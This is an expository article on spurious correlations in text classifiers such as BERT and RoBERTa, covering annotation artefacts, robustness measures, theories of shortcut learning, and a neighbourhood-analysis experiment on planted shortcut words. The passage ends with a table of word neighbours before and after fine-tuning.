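# Spurious correlations in text classifiers and their detection and mitigation through neighbourhood analysis

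## Text classifiers, word representations and spurious correlations

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. Developers usually train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled, using an algorithm that adjusts it until its outputs match those labels. This procedure does not specify which parts of a text justify its label. If an irrelevant word happens to appear mostly under one label, the classifier may come to depend on it, and will then fail on texts where the coincidence does not hold. Researchers call such a link between a feature of the text and a label a spurious correlation.

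Neighbourhood analysis is one way to study spurious correlations. A modern classifier encodes every word as a list of numbers, so a researcher can find the words whose lists are most similar to a given word's, before and after training on the labelled texts. If the classifier has learned to depend on an irrelevant word, that word may have moved closer to words that do signal the label.

### How a classifier turns a review into a label

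A classifier given the review "The performances were excellent." first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An encoder, a large neural network, then turns the tokens into numbers. Much of this research starts from BERT, an encoder described by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) still presents it as the most widely used encoder of its type. BERT's smaller version has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and about 110 million parameters, which are the numbers set during training.

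BERT is trained in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the algorithm selects 15% of the tokens in a collection of books and Wikipedia articles and masks most of them, and the network learns to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. This stage needs no human labels and does not include sentiment classification as a task. RoBERTa, the encoder used in the best-known neighbourhood experiments, has nearly the same design. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained it for longer than BERT, on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

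The encoder outputs one vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smaller versions) for each token. To label a whole review, the classifier needs a single vector, called the pooled representation. BERT uses the vector of a special marker placed before every text, while some other systems average the token vectors. A small final layer, the classification head, multiplies the pooled representation by one set of weights per label to give each label a score. It then converts the scores to probabilities. For example, scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become 88% and 12%.

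The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task. With two labels, the head adds only 1,536 weights to the encoder's 110 million parameters, but Devlin and colleagues' procedure adjusts all of them. Fine-tuning can therefore change how the encoder represents words as well as how the head uses the encoder's output.

What fine-tuning normally minimises is the average error on the training data. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or simply standard training. With $n$ labelled texts to learn from, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make

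$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

as small as possible. Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on text number $i$, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A correct label with probability 0.9 costs 0.11; one with probability 0.1 costs 2.30. Every text counts equally in the sum, and an unusual kind of text therefore counts only as much as its numbers allow.

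Classifiers of this sort are still used alongside much larger, prompted language models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews and other standard tasks. The encoders were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency.

### Measuring which words are close

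A vector of 768 numbers is a position in a space of 768 dimensions, and it makes sense to ask which words lie near each other there. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths.

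Suppose an encoder represents words in two dimensions, with "movie" as (3, 4), "film" as (4, 3), "music" as (5, 0) and "horrible" as (−4, 3). All four vectors have length 5. The cosine similarity of "movie" and "film" is their dot product, 12 + 12 = 24, divided by the product of their lengths, 5 × 5 = 25, which gives 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.6 for "movie" and "music", and 0 for "movie" and "horrible". The nearest neighbour of "movie" is therefore "film", which is also the closest to it in meaning.

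If fine-tuning shifts "movie" to (−3, 4) and leaves the other words in place, its similarity to "film" drops to 0 and its similarity to "horrible" rises to 0.96. (In practice, all the words would move.) Neighbourhood analysis looks for changes like this across the whole vocabulary. It also works for complete texts, since each training review has its own pooled vector.

### Spurious and genuine tokens

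*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates spurious correlation with a training set of four short reviews. The three positive reviews are "The performances were excellent", "strong and exquisite performances" and "The leads deliver stunning performances", and the negative one is "The movie was horrible". Because "performances" appears only in the positive reviews, a classifier that relies on that word labels "lackluster performances" as positive.

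The error is less surprising given the word counts. "Performances" occurs in all three positive reviews and not in the negative one, while "excellent", "strong", "exquisite" and "stunning" occur once each. The rule "positive if the review contains 'performances', otherwise negative" classifies every training review correctly. The bias ratio of "performances", the share of training texts containing the word that have a particular label, is 3 out of 3. "Lackluster" does not occur in the training reviews, so only what the encoder retained from pretraining could counteract the rule.

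"Performances" is a spurious token here because it correlates with the label without being a reason for it, whereas "excellent" is a genuine token. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, make the same distinction between "Spielberg" and "wonderful" in film reviews. They count a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the choice of label. This test relies heavily on judgement, and stricter, formal definitions exist, but their two annotators agreed on about 96% of the words. The disagreements came mainly from slang and abbreviations.

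Whether a token is genuine or spurious depends on the task. For a classifier that sorts reviews by whether they discuss the acting, "performances" would be a clearly genuine token.

### Correlations in the data and shortcuts in the model

A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset, and a given classifier may or may not use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves the term "shortcut" for a spurious correlation that a classifier does use.

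Many different rules can fit the same data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, size and position would each have separated the two. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

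A text dataset alone cannot show which rule a classifier has learned. In MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the odds that a pair is labelled "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026, *UNMASK*). This ratio is calculated from the dataset, so it doesn't show whether a model relies on the word. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited such cues out of the texts and checked how the predictions changed, they found that BERT depended on some cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not, although both models were trained on the same pairs.

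### Where spurious correlations come from

The best-known historical case comes from the habits of annotators. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the task should be close to impossible, but the classifier labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored around 35%.

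Gururangan and colleagues used the name annotation artefacts for patterns that crowd workers left in the hypotheses they wrote. To contradict a premise, workers often just negated it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, often because the writer had added a purpose. Some of these patterns probably come from the instructions for SNLI, whose single worked example turned dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

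They then split the test data into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had classified correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The strongest full model they tried scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the artefacts. The drop is consistent with that conclusion, though the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

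In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always predicting the most common label on six of them. The largest relative gain was on SNLI, where people were asked to write the hypotheses. On several datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs, the model did no better than always predicting the most common label.

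*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of artefacts in hypotheses written by language models rather than crowd workers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that mark contradiction in SNLI.

Data collection can do the same damage with no annotator involved. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular corpus of real and fake news whose compilers took all the real articles from one news agency, Reuters. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Deleting the name, the topic field and thousands of duplicate articles barely lowered the scores, because the agency's house style still gave the real articles away. Classifiers from this corpus then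 did little better than chance at ranking true and false claims in another dataset, LIAR. (LIAR consists of short political claims, so the change of genre may explain part of that.)

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces every correlation that sampling introduces to the more general fault of selection, which means that the sample is not a random draw from the world. Even a perfectly random sample would contain some unwanted correlations, because some are real. Steven Spielberg's name is correlated with positive reviews because many of his films did get good reviews. Wang and Culotta point out that comments naming certain ethnic groups are more often toxic because people harass those groups. Collecting more data of the same kind will only make the estimates of such correlations more precise.

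### Measuring robustness

Robustness, one property of a trustworthy system, is the ability to keep performing a task when the inputs change in ways that should not affect the answer. For example, a robust review classifier would label "lackluster performances" negative no matter how often "performances" appeared alongside praise in its training data.

Ordinary testing often misses this kind of failure. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data as a test set. These data are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source and process as the training data, so they contain the same spurious correlations. A classifier that follows a shortcut will mostly be right on them. Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from the training data, for example because "performances" is now as common in bad reviews as in good ones.

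The following invented results, for 1,000 in-distribution reviews, show how much an average can hide.

| Group of reviews | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "performances" | 300 | 297 | 99% |
| Positive, without it | 200 | 187 | 93.5% |
| Negative, without it | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Negative, with "performances" | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All reviews | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Half of the errors fall on the 5% of reviews where the shortcut points to the wrong label. The 50% in the fourth row is the worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. Each group is defined by a label and an attribute, here whether the word is present.

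Research on neighbourhood analysis mostly uses two other measures, robust accuracy and the robustness gap. Chew and colleagues define robust accuracy as accuracy on the texts in an unbiased test set that contain a spurious token. The robustness gap is robust accuracy minus accuracy on test data with the same bias as the training data. If half the reviews with "performances" were positive and half negative, and the accuracies in the table stayed the same, robust accuracy would be 74.5% and the gap would be −20.5 points.

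Worst-group accuracy and robust accuracy are easy to confuse. A classifier that relied entirely on the shortcut would have a worst-group accuracy of 0% but a robust accuracy of about 50%, because it would still be right whenever the word appeared with its usual label. Chew and colleagues report that standard training on deliberately biased Amazon reviews gave 95.7% accuracy on biased test data and a robust accuracy of 53.3%. That robust accuracy is close to what a classifier would get by using the shortcut alone.

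Such differences also appear in datasets to which no one has deliberately added a spurious correlation. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) sorted MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present. The smallest group, entailment with negation, held 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. A BERT model with standard training reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on its worst group. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% even for the worst group, so the gap could not be detected from the training data.

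## Why training makes a classifier use spurious words

The BERT model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on MultiNLI fitted almost every training example in its worst group but misclassified about a third of that group's test examples. It had memorised the individual exceptions to the shortcut and still followed the shortcut on new texts. Explaining this requires theory about which correlations count as spurious and why a model learns to use them when better features are available. Most of the theoretical results are proofs about models far simpler than BERT, so each one needs its assumptions stated.

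### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view of what counts as spurious. They argue that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, every word should occur equally often under each:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every word } x_i.$$

They call a task with this property a competency problem. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so would not label a review from that word alone. If "amazing" predicts positive labels in a collection of reviews, it does so because reviewers often use the word in praise. A classifier that relies on this correlation has learned reviewers' habits rather than how words combine.

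Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as biased selection. In their model, an annotator draws a text from an unbiased pool. If the text contains a certain word and has a negative label, the annotator rejects it with probability $r$ and draws again. The share of texts containing the word that have a positive label is then $1/(2-r)$. This is 0.5 with no rejection, 0.6 when $r$ is one third, and 1 when the annotator rejects every such text. They suggest only that this process produces data similar to real datasets, not that annotators follow it.

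To find the affected words they use a standard test for proportions,

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of texts containing the word, $\hat p$ is its bias ratio and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias. Take a word that occurs in 400 reviews, 240 of them positive, against an expected half. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so $z$ = 4. For one word chosen in advance, chance would produce a value that high about three times in 100,000. But a researcher who tests a whole vocabulary will meet some high values by luck. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues divided a significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the cut-off near 5. The word in this example would not pass.

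It would easily exceed the threshold in a dataset four times the size. With 960 positive reviews out of 1,600, the bias ratio is still 0.6, but the denominator halves and $z$ becomes 8. Larger datasets therefore show more artefacts, because $z$ grows with the number of examples even when the bias stays the same. When Gardner and colleagues reduced SNLI to 24% of its size, far fewer words exceeded the threshold. A high $z$ can therefore mean a weak bias in a very common word. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the two highest $z$ values for the neutral label.

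Models pick up some of these weak correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models one-word inputs and compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for a label with the 50 lowest. ALBERT, trained on SNLI, gave the label a higher average probability for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The two models differ in design as well as training data, and a one-word input is unlike normal text, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge.

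Gardner and colleagues accept that sentiment words do predict sentiment, and that a company that wants its reviews sorted correctly has good reason to let a classifier use "amazing". Their complaint applies where the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. This is a large concession for anyone concerned with robustness, because "amazing" and "performances" could both have a $z$-statistic of 4, and the statistic then cannot distinguish between them.

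### Causal definitions

On a causal definition, the correlation between a word and a label is spurious if changing the word would not change the true label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a collection where reviewers tend to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only the correlation for "pizza" is spurious.

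Eisenstein uses a small random grammar to show that this definition can be met without the competency condition, and vice versa. Suppose 80% of the generated texts about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The dish then predicts the label well, although swapping one dish for the other never changes the sentiment. Now suppose that positive texts are split evenly between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative texts between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Every word occurs equally often under both labels, so the competency condition holds, but changing any one of them reverses the sentiment. The condition holds only if this balance is exact. A richer grammar requires more such coincidences, so in practice almost every word will correlate with the label to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires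 knowledge of the task.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the causal idea into a requirement on the classifier. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have read had $Z$ been $z$. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

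Nobody can observe both versions of a real review, so Veitch and colleagues derived consequences of invariance that can be tested in ordinary data. These depend on whether the label affects the text or the text affects the label. When a reviewer settles on a star rating and then writes a text to explain it, the label affects the text, and an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label. When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text affects the label. If $Z$ and the label are then linked only by a common cause, the predictions must be independent of $Z$ overall.

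Researchers fine-tuned BERT with a penalty for breaking one of two conditions. In MultiNLI, workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, so the label shaped the text. The penalty that matched this process greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered average accuracy, while the mismatched penalty brought no improvement. In one experiment on Amazon reviews, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to the irrelevant change. The right remedy for a spurious correlation therefore depends on how the data were produced, which a researcher has to know from outside the dataset. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient for invariance, so a classifier that meets them may still respond to irrelevant changes.

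*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts "Spielberg" in film reviews with "not" in natural language inference, using two quantities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label produces the label in question. Both are low for "Spielberg", whereas "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient. An ideal classifier would therefore ignore "Spielberg" and "performances", but it has to use "not" in combination with the words around it.

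This difference affects how to test a model. A tester can check whether a classifier relies on names by swapping one director's name for another. Swapping "not" for "also" should change the answer, so the tester has to keep "not" and alter other words, which creates other problems. Joshi and colleagues found this with word overlap, another feature that is necessary but insufficient. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa scored 93.6% when the pairs came from MultiNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a purpose-built test set. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so the drop is larger than the shortcut alone would cause.

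### The limits of balancing

One response to biased data is to add or remove examples until the words no longer predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this cannot succeed completely. Their example is a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once under each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A classifier can still fit the set by memorising pairs of words, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

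Balancing pairs of words as well would only move the problem to groups of three. It would also leave nothing to learn from this dataset, where the pairs carry all the information. The same happens to any dataset once the curator has balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and keep enough signal.

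Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand less. This is a good argument against trying to remove every correlation, but a much weaker one against removing a particular correlation that is spurious under the causal definitions. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and improve generalisation.

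### Simplicity bias

The four phrases also show why a network might prefer a shortcut. Their labels follow the logical function XOR (exclusive or), so only the two words together determine the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer, trained in the usual way on small random batches. It proves that if the data also contain a shortcut that a linear rule can use, the network learns the shortcut first. An amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut is no longer enough when the shortcut is present.

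Researchers call the general tendency to rely on simple features simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme form in networks trained on data where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. The data were synthetic or made from images, and features in ordinary text rarely predict the label equally well.

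A classifier comes to use spurious words partly because it can learn them quickly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a network learns a spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature is still stronger after its strength is discounted for how often it misleads. The proof approximates the network as linear in its parameters.

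The amount of training data also affects which features a classifier learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where a more complex rule is preferred only if its better predictions shorten the description of the data by more than the rule adds to the total length. This reduction grows with more data, so a learner may replace a simple shortcut with a complex feature. In other cases, the extra data lead it to learn complex, unreliable cues. Their theory matched the behaviour of networks on a partly synthetic benchmark.

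### Why the shortcut survives training

Learning a shortcut quickly does not explain why a classifier keeps it after fitting all the data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a classifier can keep a shortcut even when a stable feature completely determines the label. The shortcut adds nothing in that case, so the usual explanation, that it helps the classifier predict, cannot be why the classifier keeps it.

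Each example has the form $x = (Bz, y, \delta)$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label. The first entry is a shortcut $z$, which agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, multiplied by a factor $B$. The second is the stable feature, which always equals the label, and the remaining entries $\delta$ are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with 300 entries each and $B = 10$ fitted the training data perfectly. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, although using the second entry alone would have given 100%.

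The cause lies in the way gradient descent chooses among perfect solutions. Call $y\,w \cdot x$ the margin of an example, which is positive when the classifier is right. If a linear classifier can separate the two labels, gradient descent on the standard loss converges to the direction of the max-margin solution:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

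This classifier has the smallest weights of all those that reach a margin of 1 on every example. Reaching that margin through the stable feature takes a weight of 1. The shortcut's values are ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, which reduces the squared weight from 1 to 0.01. The shortcut predicts the wrong label on the exceptions, but with enough noise entries the classifier can fit each exception by giving small weights to its random noise values. This memorisation doesn't help on new examples, and it resembles the behaviour of Sagawa and colleagues' BERT model on its worst group.

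Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the noise has enough dimensions and $B$ is large enough. This holds even when the model doesn't have more parameters than examples. To fix this, they propose loss functions that push all margins towards the same value instead of letting the margins of easy examples grow. In their linear setting, with fewer dimensions than examples, a classifier with equal margins uses only the stable feature.

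Tuning the classifier in the usual way may not help. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They prove that, at the penalty strength that gives the best in-distribution results, a stronger penalty makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation. Weakening the penalty could therefore make the model learn less of it, but would worsen results on the kind of test data that developers normally have.

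### Whitening the representations

The factor $B$ in that example has a counterpart in real encoders, whose representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse this for a linear probe, which is a classification head trained on representations that stay fixed. They measure the variance of the representations along each of their principal directions, and rewrite the max-margin problem in units that make every variance equal to 1. The quantity to minimise becomes

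$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the weight on direction $k$ in the new units and $\lambda_k$ is the original variance. A weight of 1 costs 0.04 along a direction with variance 25, and 1 along a direction with variance 1. The head therefore favours high-variance directions, which Holstege and colleagues take as their definition of simple features. The max-margin argument assumes separable data and a vanishing penalty on the weights, but they show that an ordinary fixed penalty produces the same preference.

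Whitening removes the preference by centring the representations, rescaling them and removing the correlations between coordinates, so that every direction has variance 1 before the head is trained. It doesn't require knowing which feature is spurious. Holstege and colleagues prove that in synthetic data like Puli and colleagues', with balanced labels and more noise dimensions than examples, a classifier trained on whitened representations relies mostly on the core feature. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time and has five times the scale of the core feature, and there is little variation in either, their formulas give a weight of about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the shortcut.

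On real data, the benefit of whitening depended on the benchmark. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the shortcut. It also brought a significant gain on CelebA, a set of face photographs. On MultiNLI, the only text benchmark of the three, the change was not statistically significant. Adding whitening to NeuronTune, a more elaborate method, lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

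On MultiNLI, whitening had its intended effect of making the new head use lower-variance directions, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in their sense, and that a classifier may need it, as Joshi and colleagues argued. The evidence for equating simple features with spurious ones is therefore much stronger in images than in text.

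### A toy model of drifting words

The max-margin results describe how a classifier's head uses fixed representations, but fine-tuning also changes the representations. A very small model can illustrate how fine-tuning might move a spurious word's representation closer to those of genuine words, though it leaves out most of what a real encoder does.

Give each word one vector, and let the classifier average the $m$ word vectors of a text into a single vector $h$. The predicted probability of a positive label is $p = \sigma(w \cdot h)$, where $w$ is the weight vector of the head and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability. The true label $y$ is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Differentiating the standard loss shows that one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the vector of each word in the text by

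$$\Delta x_j = \frac{\eta}{m}\,(y - p)\,w.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every word in the text. In a positive review, "excellent" and "performances" move along $w$ by the same amount, and in a negative review every word moves the opposite way. Words that appear in texts with the same label therefore drift together, whether or not their meanings relate to that label.

How far a word drifts depends on how often it appears and how strongly it favours one label. At the start of training $p$ is about 0.5, so each positive review pushes a word by +0.5 and each negative one by −0.5, in units of $\eta w/m$. The word with 240 positive reviews out of 400 receives a net push of 120 − 80 = 40, and an evenly divided word receives none. If all texts have the same length and $w$ stays fixed, the net push equals $\sqrt{n}\,z/2$, with $n$ and $z$ as in Gardner and colleagues' test. A frequent word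 can therefore move a long way even if its bias is modest.

Now suppose that "book" occurs mainly in positive reviews and "movie" mainly in negative ones. Suppose also that $w$ points along the second axis, and that training shifts "book" and "excellent" by +3 on that axis and "movie" by −3.

| Word | Vector before | Vector after |
|---|---|---|
| book | (1, 0.1) | (1, 3.1) |
| movie | (1, −0.1) | (1, −3.1) |
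| excellent | (0.2, 1) | (0.2, 4) |

The cosine similarity of "book" and "movie" falls from 0.98 to −0.81, while that of "book" and "excellent" rises from 0.29 to 0.97. The nearest neighbour of "book" has changed from a word of similar meaning to a word of praise. (Chew and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in RoBERTa.)

The formula also suggests why a classifier may learn little from genuine words. As the classifier improves, $y - p$ shrinks. Once a shortcut has raised the probability of a positive review to 0.95, each further update is a tenth of its initial size, so a rare but genuine word in that review will barely move.

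A transformer such as BERT differs from this model in several ways. After the first layer, a word no longer has a single vector, because each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words. The push on a word passes back through all those layers, so two words in the same text generally receive different pushes. BERT's head also reads the vector of a special marker instead of an average, and $w$ changes during training along with the other parameters. Words share the parameters of the upper layers, so the representation of a word that never occurs in the training texts can change, whereas in the toy model it stays the same. The toy model makes the drift plausible, but only measurements on real encoders can show whether it happens.

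### Feature distortion

Uneven movement can do damage even when the pretrained representations were good to begin with. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, prove this for a linear network $f(x) = v^\top B x$, in which $B$ plays the part of the encoder and $v$ that of the head. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, the targets in $Y$ and squared error as the loss, the gradient for the encoder is

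$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

Because $X$ is the last factor in the update, training changes the encoder only along directions that occur in the training inputs. In any direction perpendicular to all of them, the features stay the same as after pretraining. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the features that changed. On an unfamiliar input, the new head is therefore applied to old features that no longer match it. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

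Their proof assumes that the pretrained features are nearly ideal, that the head starts from random or zero weights, and that the test data include directions absent from training. They tested the prediction on ten image datasets with shifted test data. On average, fine-tuning the whole network gave better in-distribution accuracy than training the head alone (85.1% versus 82.9%) but worse accuracy on the shifted data (59.3% versus 66.2%). Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network did best on both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. Starting with a good head leaves smaller errors to correct, so fine-tuning changes the encoder less.

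This argument applies to text only by analogy, and it covers only some of the failures. In the phrase "lackluster performances", feature distortion could explain why the classifier has trouble with "lackluster", which was absent from the training reviews, but not why it relies on "performances", which occurred in most of them. Training the head alone would not remove that reliance either, because a max-margin head can rely on a shortcut even when the representations are fixed.

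Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) make a similar point about images in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. In their experiments, training the head first ranked best on average for accuracy but fell behind on some other measures of reliability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reached 69% accuracy on corrupted images, against 74% for ordinary fine-tuning, which changed the representations more. They argue that a method for adapting a pretrained model has to counter simplicity bias as well as limit distortion.

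## How a word's neighbours change when a shortcut is planted

In the toy model, training moved "book" next to "excellent" because both words appeared in positive reviews. Chew and colleagues looked for the same movement in RoBERTa, in an experiment first posted in 2023 and published in 2024. They planted shortcuts in two datasets by deleting texts, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest, and compared the planted words' nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. Because they had chosen the shortcuts, they knew which words were spurious and could train a second model on data without the planted correlations.

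### Planting the words

The first dataset contains Amazon product reviews labelled positive or negative. Chew and colleagues randomly drew 50,000 of its 3.6 million training reviews and 50,000 of its 400,000 test reviews, and set aside a tenth of the training reviews for validation. The second dataset, Jigsaw, contains online comments from the Civil Comments platform. Several people judged each comment, and it counts as toxic if more than half of them called it toxic. Only 8% of the comments are toxic, so Chew and colleagues discarded enough of the others to balance the two labels. They again used 50,000 comments for training and 50,000 for testing.

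They then filtered the texts until three words predicted the label perfectly:

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{book}) = 1, \quad p(\text{negative} \mid \text{movie}) = 1, \quad p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{people}) = 1.$$

Planting the shortcuts means removing every negative review that contains "book", every positive review that contains "movie" and every non-toxic comment that contains "people". Reviews that contain both "book" and "movie" are removed regardless of label, because "book" can appear only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones. Each planted word then has a bias ratio of 1. The remaining text is unchanged, so the planted words still appear in sentences that real people wrote.

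For comparison, Chew and colleagues drew a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered data. They call this sample unbiased, although it retains any correlations that occur naturally in the reviews and comments.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Chew (2023) credits the filtering design to earlier studies, including the one by Joshi and colleagues. "Book" and "movie" were convenient choices because both appear often in the reviews and were close together in the pretrained space, which makes it easy to see whether training separates them.

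### Listing the neighbours

Chew and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa for six passes over the training data. Their procedure for finding a word's neighbours is the same for the pretrained and the fine-tuned encoder:

1. Put the word between the markers that RoBERTa uses for the start and end of a text, with nothing else.
2. Run the encoder and average the vectors that its last layer produces. The result is the word's representation.
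3. Do the same for each of the 50,265 items in RoBERTa's vocabulary.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the chosen word and every other item, and rank the items from most to least similar.

The table gives a few of the neighbours they report.

| Word | Planted label | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | negative | film, music, online, picture | baffled, flawed, disappointing, fooled |
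| book | positive | cook, store, meat, library | benefited, perfect, amazingly, remarkable |
| people | toxic | women, things, person, citizens | stupidity, idiots, hypocrisy, coward |

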